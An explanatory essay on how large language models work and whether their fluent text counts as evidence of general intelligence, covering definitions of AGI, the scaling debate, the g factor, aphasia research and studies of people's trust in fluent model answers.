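# Fluent text as evidence of general intelligence, and the claim that scaling alone will produce it

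## Language models, scale and the two claims in dispute

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers train it on a very large amount of text, then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs, and they write grammatical, coherent and relevant prose on almost any subject. Some people take this fluency as a sign of general intelligence, meaning competence across a wide range of cognitive tasks, including new ones. Some, often the same people, hold that larger versions of existing models will be enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), an artificial system with general intelligence at about the human level. This second claim became famous in May 2022, when Nando de Freitas, a co-author of the paper on DeepMind's multi-task network Gato, wrote that getting to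 AGI was now "all about scale".

### How a model writes a sentence

Before text reaches the network, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens and replaces each one with a number. Tokens can be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", which become 359, 71 and 66291, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026). The full list typically has between 50,000 and 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers who use these models.

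For any sequence of tokens, the network outputs a probability for every entry in that list. A sampling program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. Here is the loop at work on a short sentence, with invented probabilities and only three candidates at each step:

| Text so far | Probabilities for the next token | Token drawn |
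|---|---|---|
| The kettle is on the | stove 0.6, table 0.3, moon 0.1 | stove |
| The kettle is on the stove | full stop 0.7, and 0.2, again 0.1 | full stop |
| The kettle is on the stove. | end marker 0.8, It 0.15, She 0.05 | end marker |

The end marker is a special token that stops the loop. The probability of this whole continuation is the product of the three draws, 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.34. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the general rule, in which the upright bar means "given":

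P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Always picking the most likely token produces dull, repetitive text. But as Barolo explains, if a system samples from the raw probabilities, there are so many unlikely tokens that it picks one often enough to derail the passage. Most systems therefore adjust a setting called temperature, written τ. The sampler raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the first row of the table, a temperature of 0.5 moves "stove" from 0.6 to about 0.78 and "moon" from 0.1 to about 0.02, while a temperature of 2 moves them to about 0.47 and 0.19. Because sampling is random, the same question can get different answers on different runs, so a single brilliant or foolish reply is weak evidence about the model.

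The probabilities come from a Transformer, the network design behind nearly all LLMs. It turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "bat", whose vector may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text.

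### Parameters, data and compute

The rules for this mixing are in the network's parameters, numbers that start out random and are set by training rather than by hand. During training the network gets real text and, at each position, outputs its probabilities for the next token. The penalty for a position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.6 gives a penalty of 0.51, and a probability of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.30. An algorithm then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and the process repeats over trillions of tokens. The text itself supplies the right answers, so no human has to label anything. The average penalty is the model's loss, or prediction error.

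The scale of a language model's training is described by its number of parameters, amount of training data and training compute. One of Meta's Llama 3.1 models has 405 billion parameters in 126 layers. Dolma, a public collection of training data, holds three trillion tokens, 85.3% of them from an archive of web pages. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, which is roughly six per parameter per token by a common rule of thumb. A model with 400 billion parameters trained once through a dataset the size of Dolma would therefore need about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

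Scaling means increasing these three quantities. Few people would take the scaling claim seriously if scaling had not already worked so well. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, recounts that much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023 came from multiplying the amount of this training by a million. The models gained new abilities as they grew, though the training procedure stayed roughly the same. Earlier networks had each done one job, such as translation or judging the mood of a review. It surprised the field that models trained only to predict the next token could handle a vast range of tasks.

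### From base model to agent

The training described so far is pre-training, the first and broadest stage. It produces a base model, which only continues text. If given an instruction, it continues the text as if the instruction were the start of a document. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant in two main ways.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model to predict the next token, using examples of instructions paired with good responses. OpenAI used only about 13,000 such demonstrations from human writers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, and an algorithm makes those that score highly more probable. The score may come from a second network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. For mathematics and programming, it can come from a direct check, such as whether the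 final answer is correct.

A base model's probabilities estimate how a piece of human writing would continue. After reinforcement learning, they also reflect which outputs earn a good score. An LLM still generates text one token at a time, but the remark that it "only predicts the next token" no longer describes everything its training rewarded.

The people who build these systems disagree about how much each stage contributes. Microsoft AI (2026), in a technical report on its model MAI-Thinking-1, credits the early stages with "broad predictive competence and knowledge" and assigns long tasks and the use of computation at answering time to reinforcement learning. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains this division by noting that ordinary text seldom contains the patterns or the feedback that accurate multi-step reasoning needs. OpenAI's chief scientist,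 Pachocki (2026), gives more weight to pre-training. He writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many other techniques are mostly ways of harnessing an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Both views could be right if the ability forms in pre-training and only becomes dependable afterwards. The loss cannot settle the disagreement because it measures only the first stage. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

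Post-training also accounts for much of the difference between the chatbot of 2022 and the agent of 2026. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, began its answers immediately. A network has a fixed number of layers, so a model that answers a hard problem in one or two tokens can do very little computation on it. A reasoning model first writes out intermediate steps, its chain of thought, and each step becomes part of the input for the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, illustrates the difference with a riddle about a thing that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until someone grinds it, and sits dry until it drowns. The system without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and explained, line by line, why that fitted. Its answer was wrong but as fluent as the correct one, "coffee bean", which the reasoning system chose after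 also considering a pencil and a candle.

Tools account for the rest of the difference. Without them, a language model asked for today's weather in Vienna can only invent a forecast or reply that it has none. A model with tools outputs a structured request that names a weather service and the city. The surrounding software runs the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. An agent repeats this cycle many times, searching, running code, checking the results and choosing the next step, until it has finished a task. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading systems now pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine and write working software from simple prompts, none of which they did reliably when ChatGPT launched. A conclusion about "language models" reached in 2022 may not apply to these systems.

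### The two claims

The evidence claim is that fluent output is evidence, though not proof, that the system producing it has general intelligence. A likelihood ratio measures the strength of this evidence. It is the probability of such fluency if the system has general intelligence, divided by the probability if it doesn't. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. If someone starts out 10% confident that a system is generally intelligent (odds of 1 to 9), a ratio of 2 raises that confidence to 18%, and a ratio of 20 raises it to 69%.

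The strength of the evidence depends mostly on the denominator, the probability that a system without wider competence would still write fluently. Training aims directly at producing plausible text, so such a system may be just as likely to write fluently, in which case the ratio is close to 1. If nothing could write well about almost everything without that competence, the ratio is large. The claim also concerns only fluency. Correct proofs and working programs are a different kind of evidence, and a person could conclude from them that a model is generally intelligent while giving fluency no weight.

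The scaling claim is that present methods, given enough parameters, data and compute, will produce AGI without any fundamentally new idea. It does not cover whether AGI could be reached in other ways, or whether anyone will find the money and electricity to reach it this way. *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, in The New Atlantis, presents the reasoning behind the claim: because human thought produced the training text, a network that predicts such text well enough might have to model the process that produced it, and so come to approximate reasoning itself. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said in 2023 that the question of what it means to predict the next token well enough is deeper than it seems.

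*General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, a 2025 position paper, takes the opposite side. Its authors asked leading models to program in unfamiliar syntaxes and found that they struggled to transfer their skills from familiar ones. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did best, but it also performed worse in the unfamiliar syntaxes. The authors hypothesize that further progress requires a fundamental overhaul of pre-training. Their experiment shows a weakness in the models of that time, but a test of existing models can't determine whether greater size would have cured it.

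The evidence claim is about what an observation tells us now, and the scaling claim is about what a course of action would bring about. Neither follows from the other, and each of the four combinations is a position that a sensible person could hold:

| | Accepts the scaling claim | Rejects the scaling claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts the evidence claim** | Fluent models already show some general intelligence, and larger ones will reach AGI. | Fluency is a real sign of some general intelligence, but the remaining gap, perhaps in learning from experience, needs a new method. |
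| **Rejects the evidence claim** | Fluency says little, because imitation would produce it anyway. Enough scaling will still bring general ability, and harder tests will reveal it. | Fluency says little, and a larger imitator is still an imitator. |

Many arguments bear on only one of the two claims. Keller and Eisenmann, for example, argue that a simple training objective does not rule out complex processing inside the network, just as the simple evolutionary aims of surviving and reproducing gave rise to elaborate social behaviour. If they are right, one common reason for rejecting the evidence claim fails, but the scaling claim is unaffected.

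The upper right cell needs some care. Anyone who thinks fluent text already shows that AGI exists must grant that present methods are enough to produce it, but not that scaling alone did so. Ideas introduced along the way, such as reinforcement learning on checkable problems, may be responsible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of the gains since January 2025 to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use. The term "present methods" also covered less in May 2022 than it does today.

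### Why forecasters care

Anyone who tries to date the arrival of AGI needs a starting point and a rate of travel. The evidence claim bears on the starting point, because a person who reads general intelligence into today's fluent systems will think that less remains to be done. The scaling claim decides what sort of thing remains. If it is true, the wait is a matter of resources, and simple arithmetic gives a first estimate:

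years to AGI = log(compute needed ÷ compute used now) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

In an invented example, closing a 10,000-fold gap in compute takes four years if compute grows tenfold a year. Someone persuaded by fluent text that the gap is only 100-fold would expect it to take two. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, makes a serious forecast of this general kind in its *Direct Approach Interactive Model*. The group estimates how much compute would be required for transformative AI, meaning AI whose wide use would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It also projects investment, algorithmic progress, and the supply and cost of computing power, and derives a range of dates.

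If the scaling claim is false, the formula gives at best the time until there is enough compute for a method that nobody has yet. A forecaster then has to add the time needed to find that method, and has no growth curve from which to extrapolate it.

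## What counts as general intelligence

Whether fluent text is evidence of general intelligence, and whether scaling alone will produce it, both depend on what "general intelligence" means, which nobody has settled. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) first appeared in a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can handle almost any operation that would otherwise need a person. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined the term independently in 2001. Definitions have since diverged widely. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists one that requires intelligence about as flexible and reliable as a human's, and another that requires every human cognitive skill at a level above the smartest humans.

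### Tasks that people can do

The most common informal definition of a generally intelligent system is one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. A 2026 comment in *Nature* starts from this definition and argues that current models already qualify. "Cognitive" rules out physical work such as plumbing, but the position paper *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) points out that the definition still leaves unclear which tasks and which people count. Matching one ordinary person is a modest standard, but no human has ever met the standard of doing everything that at least one person can do, which includes proving theorems, translating Finnish and composing fugues.

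Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, choose the lower bar, median human performance on most cognitive tasks. Whether a system meets it still depends on which tasks are counted. A system that passes every written exam and fails every month-long job would score 90% on a list of 90 exams and 10 jobs, but 10% on a list of 10 exams and 90 jobs.

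OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues like this measure but note that some things we associate with intelligence, such as emotional insight, have no clearly defined economic value.

### Performance in every computable environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, avoid choosing tasks by including all of them. They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn this into a formula:

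Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that turns everything that has happened so far into a next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that turns the same history into the next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
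- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Three invented environments with K equal to 3, 5 and 10 have weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earns the full reward in the most complex one and nothing in the others scores about 0.001. A crude learner that earns half the reward in each of the two simpler ones scores about 0.078, or 80 times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

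No program can compute K in general, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure K. Switching languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, but 20 bits are enough to change a weight by a factor of about a million.

### Efficiency at learning new skills

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, rejects this universal scale. He argues that generality only makes sense relative to a range of tasks, and that the only range we know how to assess is the human one. He also objects to measuring performance at all, because developers can buy any amount of skill at a task with enough built-in knowledge or practice data. For him a system's intelligence is its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". His formula averages this quantity over the tasks:

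ω × θ × Σ Pr(C) × GD ÷ (P + E)

θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value we place on solving it. C is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and Pr(C) is its probability. The other three terms are amounts of information, expressed as fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. P (priors) is the information the system started with, and E (experience) is the relevant new information it received in training. GD (generalization difficulty) is how much of the solution is in neither the system's starting state nor the simplest program that handles the training situations perfectly.

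Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalization difficulty (GD) of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.2, so it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The second needs experience of 0.9, so it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.6. By this measure, the first is more than three times as intelligent, even though both perform the task equally well.

This definition changes what we should measure. In Chollet's scheme, a network whose parameters no longer change is a "skill program", the product of intelligence, and the intelligent system is the procedure that trained it. Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about Legg and Hutter's measure, arguing that the right comparison is with a language model's design and training algorithm, not with the finished model. Modern models do learn some things from the text in their prompts, though, so they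 are not purely products.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue on Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we intuitively mean by the word. I find this doubt reasonable when comparing children with adults, as Legg and Hutter do. A child learns fast but makes mistakes that an adult would avoid, and it is not obvious which of them is more intelligent.

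### Levels and test batteries

Morris and colleagues grade systems by how well they perform human tasks. Level 1 (Emerging) means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. Level 2 (Competent) means at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, Level 3 (Expert) at least the 90th, and Level 4 (Exceptional) at least the 99th. Level 5 means better than every human. A general system is rated at a level if it performs at that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. It does not need to be conscious, think like a human or have a body.

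*Levels of AGI* rated ChatGPT, as of September 2023, at Level 2 for short essays and simple programs but at Level 1 overall, so its writing was already ahead of its general ability. It suggests that "Competent AGI" (Level 2) best fits what most people mean by AGI, and that OpenAI's charter describes something closer to Level 4. It leaves open which tasks a system should be tested on and what share it must pass. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object that the scheme has five grades of performance but treats generality as all or nothing.

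*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. It lists ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points. They come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
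|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing, but its total score still fell 43 points short. Today's models, which are more than a year newer, would probably score higher.

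Adding up the points also hides weak spots. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 and still be unable to store any new memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore uses geometric means, which multiply scores together, so a single zero sharply lowers the overall score. GPT-4's general knowledge score drops from 80% to 6.3% because it scored zero on culture, while GPT-5's drops only from 90% to 87.1%.

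A harder disagreement is whether workarounds should count. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long inputs and search tools as "contortions" that mask missing memory. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. People keep notebooks too, but a person who forgot everything overnight would struggle in most jobs even with the best notebook.

Burnell and colleagues also propose ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, and would compare each system with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. They would report a percentile for each faculty instead of a single total score. One of their milestones is a system above the human median on all ten. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so more adults would reach this milestone than the one in 1,024 expected if the ten faculties were unrelated.

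### The g factor in people and in models

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. As Krakauer (2026) explains in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a single weighted sum of the scores, called the first principal component, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation between people. This component is the g factor. For example, if ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.4, the first component's share is (1 + 9 × 0.4) ÷ 10, or 46%, compared with 10% if the tests are unrelated.

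It is well established that scores on different mental tests correlate, but the cause is uncertain. Spearman suspected that a kind of mental energy was responsible. His critic Godfrey Thomson replied that scores would correlate even without it if each test drew on an overlapping sample of many small processes.

Krakauer treated language models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. He collected scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, but 58% of the entries were missing. Nineteen models had complete scores on five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component explained 90% of the variation in these scores. Part of this is progress, since newer models are better at everything, but the component still explained 77% after he subtracted the trend over time. An earlier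 study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac found 66%.

The "fall" in Krakauer's title comes from four of the benchmarks. On these, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among the next seven, and 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. He acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. With only four models, the first component would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random.

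He concludes that AI is developing towards many specialized abilities and away from AGI. This doesn't follow, because the g factor measures how scores vary together, not how high they are. If every model answered every question correctly, there would be no variation and no g factor. On the five benchmarks, the share fell from 92% to 77% between his second and third periods, while the average score rose from 59% to 80%.

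### Four test cases

The table applies each definition to a pocket calculator, an average adult, an oracle (a disembodied system that correctly answers any question but never acts) and a frontier model of late 2026. The g factor is missing because it describes a population, not a single system.

| Definition | Calculator | Average adult | Oracle | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost all human cognitive tasks | No | Yes, if the bar is one ordinary person | Only for tasks that end in an answer | Disputed |
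| Universal intelligence | Very low | Far higher, but nobody can compute it | High only where answers earn the reward | Far above the calculator; no pass mark |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Zero, since it learns nothing | The reference point | Unknown; near zero for a giant lookup table | Lower than its skill suggests, given its vast training data |
| Levels of AGI | Level 0 | About Level 2 on practised tasks, Level 1 on others | Up to Level 5 | Level 2 or above on many tasks; disputed for most |
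| Battery of human abilities | A few points at most | Below 100 | High on knowledge, low on speech and mouse control | 57 for GPT-5 in 2025 |
| OpenAI's charter | No | No | No, since it is not autonomous | Disputed |

A calculator meets none of these definitions of AGI, as it should, but an ordinary adult surprisingly fails several of them too. One requires outperforming humans at most work, which an ordinary person does not do, and Hendrycks and colleagues give 100 points only to someone who has mastered every dimension. These definitions therefore require more than the general intelligence we readily attribute to ordinary people.

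The oracle matters most for the claim that fluent text is evidence of general intelligence, because a system known only through its text looks much like an oracle. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the battery definition does not settle whether performance on request is enough for general intelligence. If it is, good answers are direct evidence, but if learning or independent action is also required, they are indirect evidence at best.

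### Pinker's objection

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the concept of general intelligence is ill-formed, as he argued in a June 2022 written debate about scaling with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He defines intelligence as the use of information to reach a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, and a change of rules can also make a clever strategy stupid. Pinker concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that we should expect better and better gadgets, not a general intelligence. He finds most descriptions of AGI either circular, like "smarter than humans in every way", or magical. He accepts the g factor but compares it to horsepower, a real quantity that doesn't explain how a car moves.

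The best reply starts from his own definition, which nearly matches Legg and Hutter's. Performance does depend on the goal and the environment, but we can still ask how well one system does across many of them. Legg and Hutter observe that Garry Kasparov would still be formidable if someone changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers rebuilt it. That difference in generality is real, and there is nothing mysterious about it. The concept also doesn't need a sharp boundary. Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum and place AGI roughly at the human median.

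Pinker is right to object to the idea of generality without limits. Chollet, who wants to build human-like AI, also calls it "conceptually unsound" to pursue general intelligence in an absolute sense. But a claim about general intelligence is clear enough to be true or false if it specifies the range of tasks and which humans are the comparison group.

### The "AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). OpenAI showed Astra doing tasks rather than holding a conversation. In a video, it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while it searched for food and booked a tennis court.

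Reporters disagreed about whether OpenAI itself was calling Astra AGI. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that OpenAI said Astra likely marks the onset of AGI, and quoted the definition in the company's charter. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, wrote that OpenAI was not officially calling it AGI. When a reporter asked, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and said it no longer triggered anything in a contract, according to a report that Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. The term had once mattered to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite reports that the two companies took AGI to mean an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit.

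Each definition requires different evidence about Astra. The charter's definition requires comparisons with workers across most of the economy. For the battery, whether Astra can remember next month what it learned today matters more than whether it booked a tennis court. Chollet's definition depends on how much training Astra needed. In June 2026, Genewein and colleagues wrote that current models were not yet general enough for AGI at the human median, which is Level 2. Anyone who accepts that assessment and thinks Astra meets the charter's definition must believe that the best models went from below Level 2 to about Level 4 in three months.

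## Fluent language and thinking as separate abilities

Research on the human brain suggests that writing well and reasoning well are separate abilities. GPT-4 could write a competent business letter in 2023, yet it scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning on the test battery of Hendrycks and colleagues. We seldom meet that combination in people, so it is easy to mistake the two abilities for one.

### Formal and functional competence

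Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, divide language mastery into two kinds of competence. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. It lets English speakers judge that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not, or that "a days" is wrong but "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to get things done in the world. It draws on abilities that are not specific to language: reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of events in a story, and working out what other people think and want.

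A sentence can be grammatical but make no sense, or the reverse. In 2022, language researchers writing in The Conversation gave OpenAI's GPT-3 the words "Peanut butter and feathers taste great together because", and it continued "they both have a nutty flavor". The grammar is perfect, but the claim is nonsense. "Feathers isn't food, so nobody put them in sandwich" is ungrammatical but makes sense. Mahowald and colleagues report that models handle the form of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", but can struggle to infer from it that if the syntax is better, the semantics is too.

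Language models acquired formal competence first, and with surprisingly little training. GPT-2 already wrote grammatical English in 2019, though much of it made little sense. A later model, trained on about as many words as a child might hear, scored 86% on a test of distinguishing grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, compared with 89% for people. Functional competence improved less consistently as models grew, according to Mahowald and colleagues, and developers turned to more specialized training and external tools.

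Good grammar is therefore almost no evidence of general intelligence. A system with formal competence and little else would also produce it, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Coherence over many pages is stronger evidence. Mahowald and colleagues note that an average conversation requires all the functional abilities, and a model that gets six characters' locations right throughout a long story must be tracking them somehow.

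### Aphasia and brain imaging

Aphasia is a loss of language, usually after a stroke. People with global aphasia, the most severe form, can produce and understand only a small set of words. Some can still play chess, do arithmetic, reason about cause and effect, and handle complicated social situations. If these abilities used the same brain systems as language, the brain damage should have destroyed them too.

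Brain imaging also suggests that language and thinking are separate abilities. Researchers find a person's language areas by comparing brain activity when the person reads sentences and when they read lists of made-up words. The areas that respond more to sentences form the language network, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. This network responds when people listen to speech, read or speak, but not when they do sums, solve logic problems, read computer code or listen to music. Logic and code engage a different set of regions, the multiple demand network, and people with more damage there do worse on tests of fluid intelligence. Evelina Fedorenko, who co-wrote the paper on formal and functional competence, reviewed this research with colleagues in a 2024 article in *Nature*.

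Scans alone can mislead, because a brain area may be active during a task that does not need it. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports that the network responds when people interpret events presented without words, but that they can interpret those events without it. The argument therefore depends heavily on evidence from the patients.

In some patients, however, language and reasoning are impaired together. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, report that patients with worse language did worse on complex reasoning tests, including sorting cards by several possible criteria and completing visual patterns (Raven's Matrices). The review *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language* describes a follow-up in which patients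 with aphasia had disproportionate trouble with pattern problems that required reasoning about relations, compared with those that required simple visual matching.

The two sets of findings are compatible. A large stroke can damage neighbouring regions with different functions, and silent speech may help people solve hard problems without being necessary. A few patients who reason well with almost no language show that an adult can do such reasoning without it. But these patients had spoken for decades before their strokes, so their cases do not show that the ability could have developed without language. Some neuroscientists also object to the framework itself. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) note in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that critics say it relies too heavily on one kind of brain scan, or doubt that formal and functional language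 use can be separated at all.

These patients can think without fluent language, but the dispute about chatbots is over whether a system can be fluent without thinking. Separate brain networks make that plausible, but a chess player with aphasia is not an example of it. GPT-3's text about feathers is a better example.

### How a language model divides the work

None of this shows how an artificial network is organized. A Transformer starts training with no region reserved for grammar, and training can put whatever lowers the loss anywhere in the network. Hanna and colleagues examined five models to see whether a division had emerged. They chose five formal tasks and five functional ones, and in each model they found a circuit for each task, a small part of the network (generally no more than 5%) that can do the task alone.

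One of their examples is the phrase "The keys on the cabinet", which needs a plural verb such as "are". The researchers run the model on this phrase, then run it on "The key on the cabinet" and record the network's internal values for that singular version. They then run the original phrase again, but replace everything outside the candidate circuit with the recorded values. If the model still favours "are", the circuit contains what the task requires.

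Circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with circuits for functional tasks, as expected from the brain research. But circuits for different formal tasks also overlapped little with each other, so there was no single language network like the one in the brain. The results looked more brain-like when the researchers used one task's circuit to perform another. Circuits then did better on other tasks of the same type, formal or functional, than on tasks of the other type.

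Even if language and reasoning were cleanly separated within a model, that would not show how well it reasons. Human brains have separate networks for the two and reason well, but a model that mixes them could also reason well, or it could reason badly.

### Why fluent text suggests a thinking author

ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s, imitated a psychotherapist by picking out key words and turning the user's own sentences into questions. If a user typed "I am unhappy at work", it might ask how long the user had been unhappy there. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build the program, but by his account she asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. Mahowald and colleagues cite ELIZA as proof that people will attribute intelligence to even the most basic dialogue system.

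In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. His evidence was its eloquent text about its own feelings. But people often write about their feelings, so a model trained to continue human text would produce such passages whether or not it felt anything. The Conversation attributes the mistake to our habit of automatically building a picture of a speaker's beliefs and goals when we hear a sentence. This saves a lot of effort when the speaker is a person, but it misleads us when the sentence comes from a language model. The habit can also mislead us about people. For example, listeners often judge someone with a foreign accent to be less intelligent.

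Fluent prose used to be a reasonable sign of care and knowledge because it was hard to produce. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) describes how readers treat text that is easy to process as more likely to be true, and argues that generative AI makes this cue unreliable because such text now takes almost no effort to produce. Readers still assume that fluency without knowledge is rare, so they overestimate the likelihood ratio of fluent text as evidence of knowledge.

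The best-documented experiment on this effect is reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024; publicized by UC Irvine, 2025). Across its two parts, 301 people read a model's answers to quiz or exam questions and estimated the chance that each was correct. In the first part, 122 of them saw the model's ordinary explanations. Given one correct and one incorrect answer picked at random, a reader who is guessing will be more confident in the correct one 50% of the time. The participants were more confident in the correct one about 59% to 60% of the time. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time, so the models contained useful information about their reliability that their prose did not convey.

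The other 179 people saw explanations that varied in length and stated certainty. Participants trusted "I am sure" more than "I am somewhat sure", and both more than "I am not sure". They also trusted long explanations, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, more than short ones of 24 to 34 words. The data were 25 times as probable with an effect of length as without one. The extra words did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with a nine-word statement of just the answer and its certainty. Steyvers and colleagues had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Trust in long answers would do less harm with a model that is usually correct.

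Later studies support part of this finding and complicate the rest:

- **Confidence.** *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) finds a high risk of overreliance in every language it examined, because models often express certainty when they are wrong.
- **Readability.** In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), people who edited AI-written abstracts were more confident in their edits than people who edited human-written ones. How readable they found the abstract explained most of the difference. Reviewers were about equally likely to accept the two kinds of abstract.
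- **Polish.** Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, had a model pass on a 195-word news story 100 times, with each copy based only on the previous one. On average, 8.8 of 26 tracked details survived. Names of places lasted well, while quotations and hedges vanished within a few steps. Across their five studies, readers rated text that had gone through this process as more credible and polished than the originals, though they came away with fewer facts.
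- **Length again.** *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with about 400 people, found no link between the length or readability of a chatbot's answers and how much it persuaded them. The experiment did not vary length independently, so it is weaker evidence on this point than that of Steyvers and colleagues.

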